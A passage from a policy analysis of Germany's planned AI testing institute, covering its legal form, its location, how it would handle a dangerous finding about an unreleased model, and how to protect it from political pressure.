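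A limited company does not get these freedoms automatically, as Pralle and colleagues emphasise. SPRIND has them because the Bundestag wrote them into a law. If the government quickly set up a company without such a law, the company would face the same pay rule. Bitkom therefore asks for both a cabinet decision to found the company quickly and a law to exempt it from that rule.

The British institute also complicates the case for a company, because it pays competitive salaries as part of a ministry. German law may be less flexible, and Pralle and colleagues leave open whether it would allow a public authority similar freedom. France offers a third model. INESIA has no separate legal personality and brings together four existing organisations, according to Wählisch. Germany's virtual institute is already a little like this, so the government could make it permanent. That would be cheap and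 quick, but it would not resolve the conflict with the enforcers.

A company with its own law seems the best of these options for Germany, mainly because SPRIND has already tested the arrangement. The company would still be under political control, since the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director, have extensive rights to information and be able to issue instructions.

### Berlin, Saarbrücken or Munich

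Berlin is the site for the first phase only. The government reportedly chose it so that the institute would be close to the ministries. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase as well. Much of the institute's work will be advice at short notice, some of it based on classified material. The government used a similar argument when it moved the headquarters of the foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin.

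Saarland made the most determined counter-offer. Its state premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time. The opposition Christian Democrats in the state parliament also wanted the institute in Saarbrücken, which has two Max Planck institutes, CISPA, DFKI, and branch offices of both the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, citing its technology companies and researchers. Individual members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to the BSI's headquarters.

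After the decision for Berlin, Saarland's economics minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, made strictly on the merits. The state intends to try again in the second phase. Saarland's research centres could supply testers and doctoral students, but the special audit of CISPA will not help the state's case with companies asked to share their secrets.

Germany often spreads federal institutions across the country, and Saarland is trying to replace its old industries with technology. Both aims are legitimate, but neither makes the institute better at testing models. A main office in Berlin with a small research group in Saarbrücken or Munich might satisfy more people, but it would divide the team from the start. The team hasn't been hired yet, and the government would do better to hire the first fifty people before it decides where later hires should work.

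### What happens after a dangerous finding

Wählisch warns that an institute without regulatory powers could produce impressive research that changes nothing. A company can mention in its own reports that a government institute tested its model, without disclosing what the institute found. Wählisch wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand changes, when the institute must involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office, and when it should inform the public.

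One reply is that Germany doesn't need a second regulator because the European Commission already has the necessary powers over models on the EU market. This is a good answer for released models, provided the Commission hears about the danger, but a much weaker one for an unreleased model that the institute has tested in confidence.

Wählisch wants a formal route from the institute to the authorities that can act, which conflicts with Pralle and colleagues' advice to keep developers' confidential information away from authorities that might use it for enforcement. Suppose the institute discovers that an unreleased model can take over the control systems of German waterworks. If the institute tells only the developer, the BSI cannot help the waterworks prepare. But if it sends the full results to the Federal Network Agency, other developers may refuse to cooperate.

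A rule that every developer knows before sharing a model would ease this conflict. The institute could first tell the developer about the danger and set a deadline for dealing with it. It would give the BSI the information needed to protect the waterworks, but not the model's technical secrets. If the developer released the model without dealing with the danger, the institute would inform the AI Office. Security researchers have long handled software flaws in a similar way. Some companies might refuse these terms, but without them the institute could find a serious danger after promising to keep its findings secret.

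Wählisch also suggests judging the institute by its effects rather than by the number of its papers. It could count how often a company changed a model after a test, how often it helped an authority prevent an incident, and how many other bodies adopted its testing tools. Confidentiality would prevent it from publishing every case, but it could publish totals and anonymous examples. The totals could overstate the institute's effect, since a company may have planned a change before the test.

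The other criticism is that a new government could give the institute a different purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch accepts that Germany cannot take politics out of a public body and should not try, because people can legitimately disagree about which risks are acceptable. He wants to protect the institute's findings through stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results.

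Bitkom puts more trust in a narrow mission and lasting support from the top of the government. A narrow mission makes it easier to notice when a minister asks for something else. But an institute that needs the chancellor's personal support is in trouble when a new chancellor takes office or the current one loses interest.

The current government could also put pressure on the institute, because it wants German companies to adopt AI quickly. In March, Wildberger told the Bundestag that others would set the standards if Germany regulated away every risk in advance (Bundesregierung, 2026). His ministry helps run the institute, and a report that a popular model was unsafe for German companies could be very unwelcome there. If the institute were a federal company, the government, as its owner, could also instruct it to delay such a report, unless its founding law protected its right to publish.

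The institute currently exists by decision of a committee of ministers, who could change its purpose at their next meeting. A law would offer limited protection. A governing majority can usually amend a law, but it would have to do so publicly in the Bundestag.
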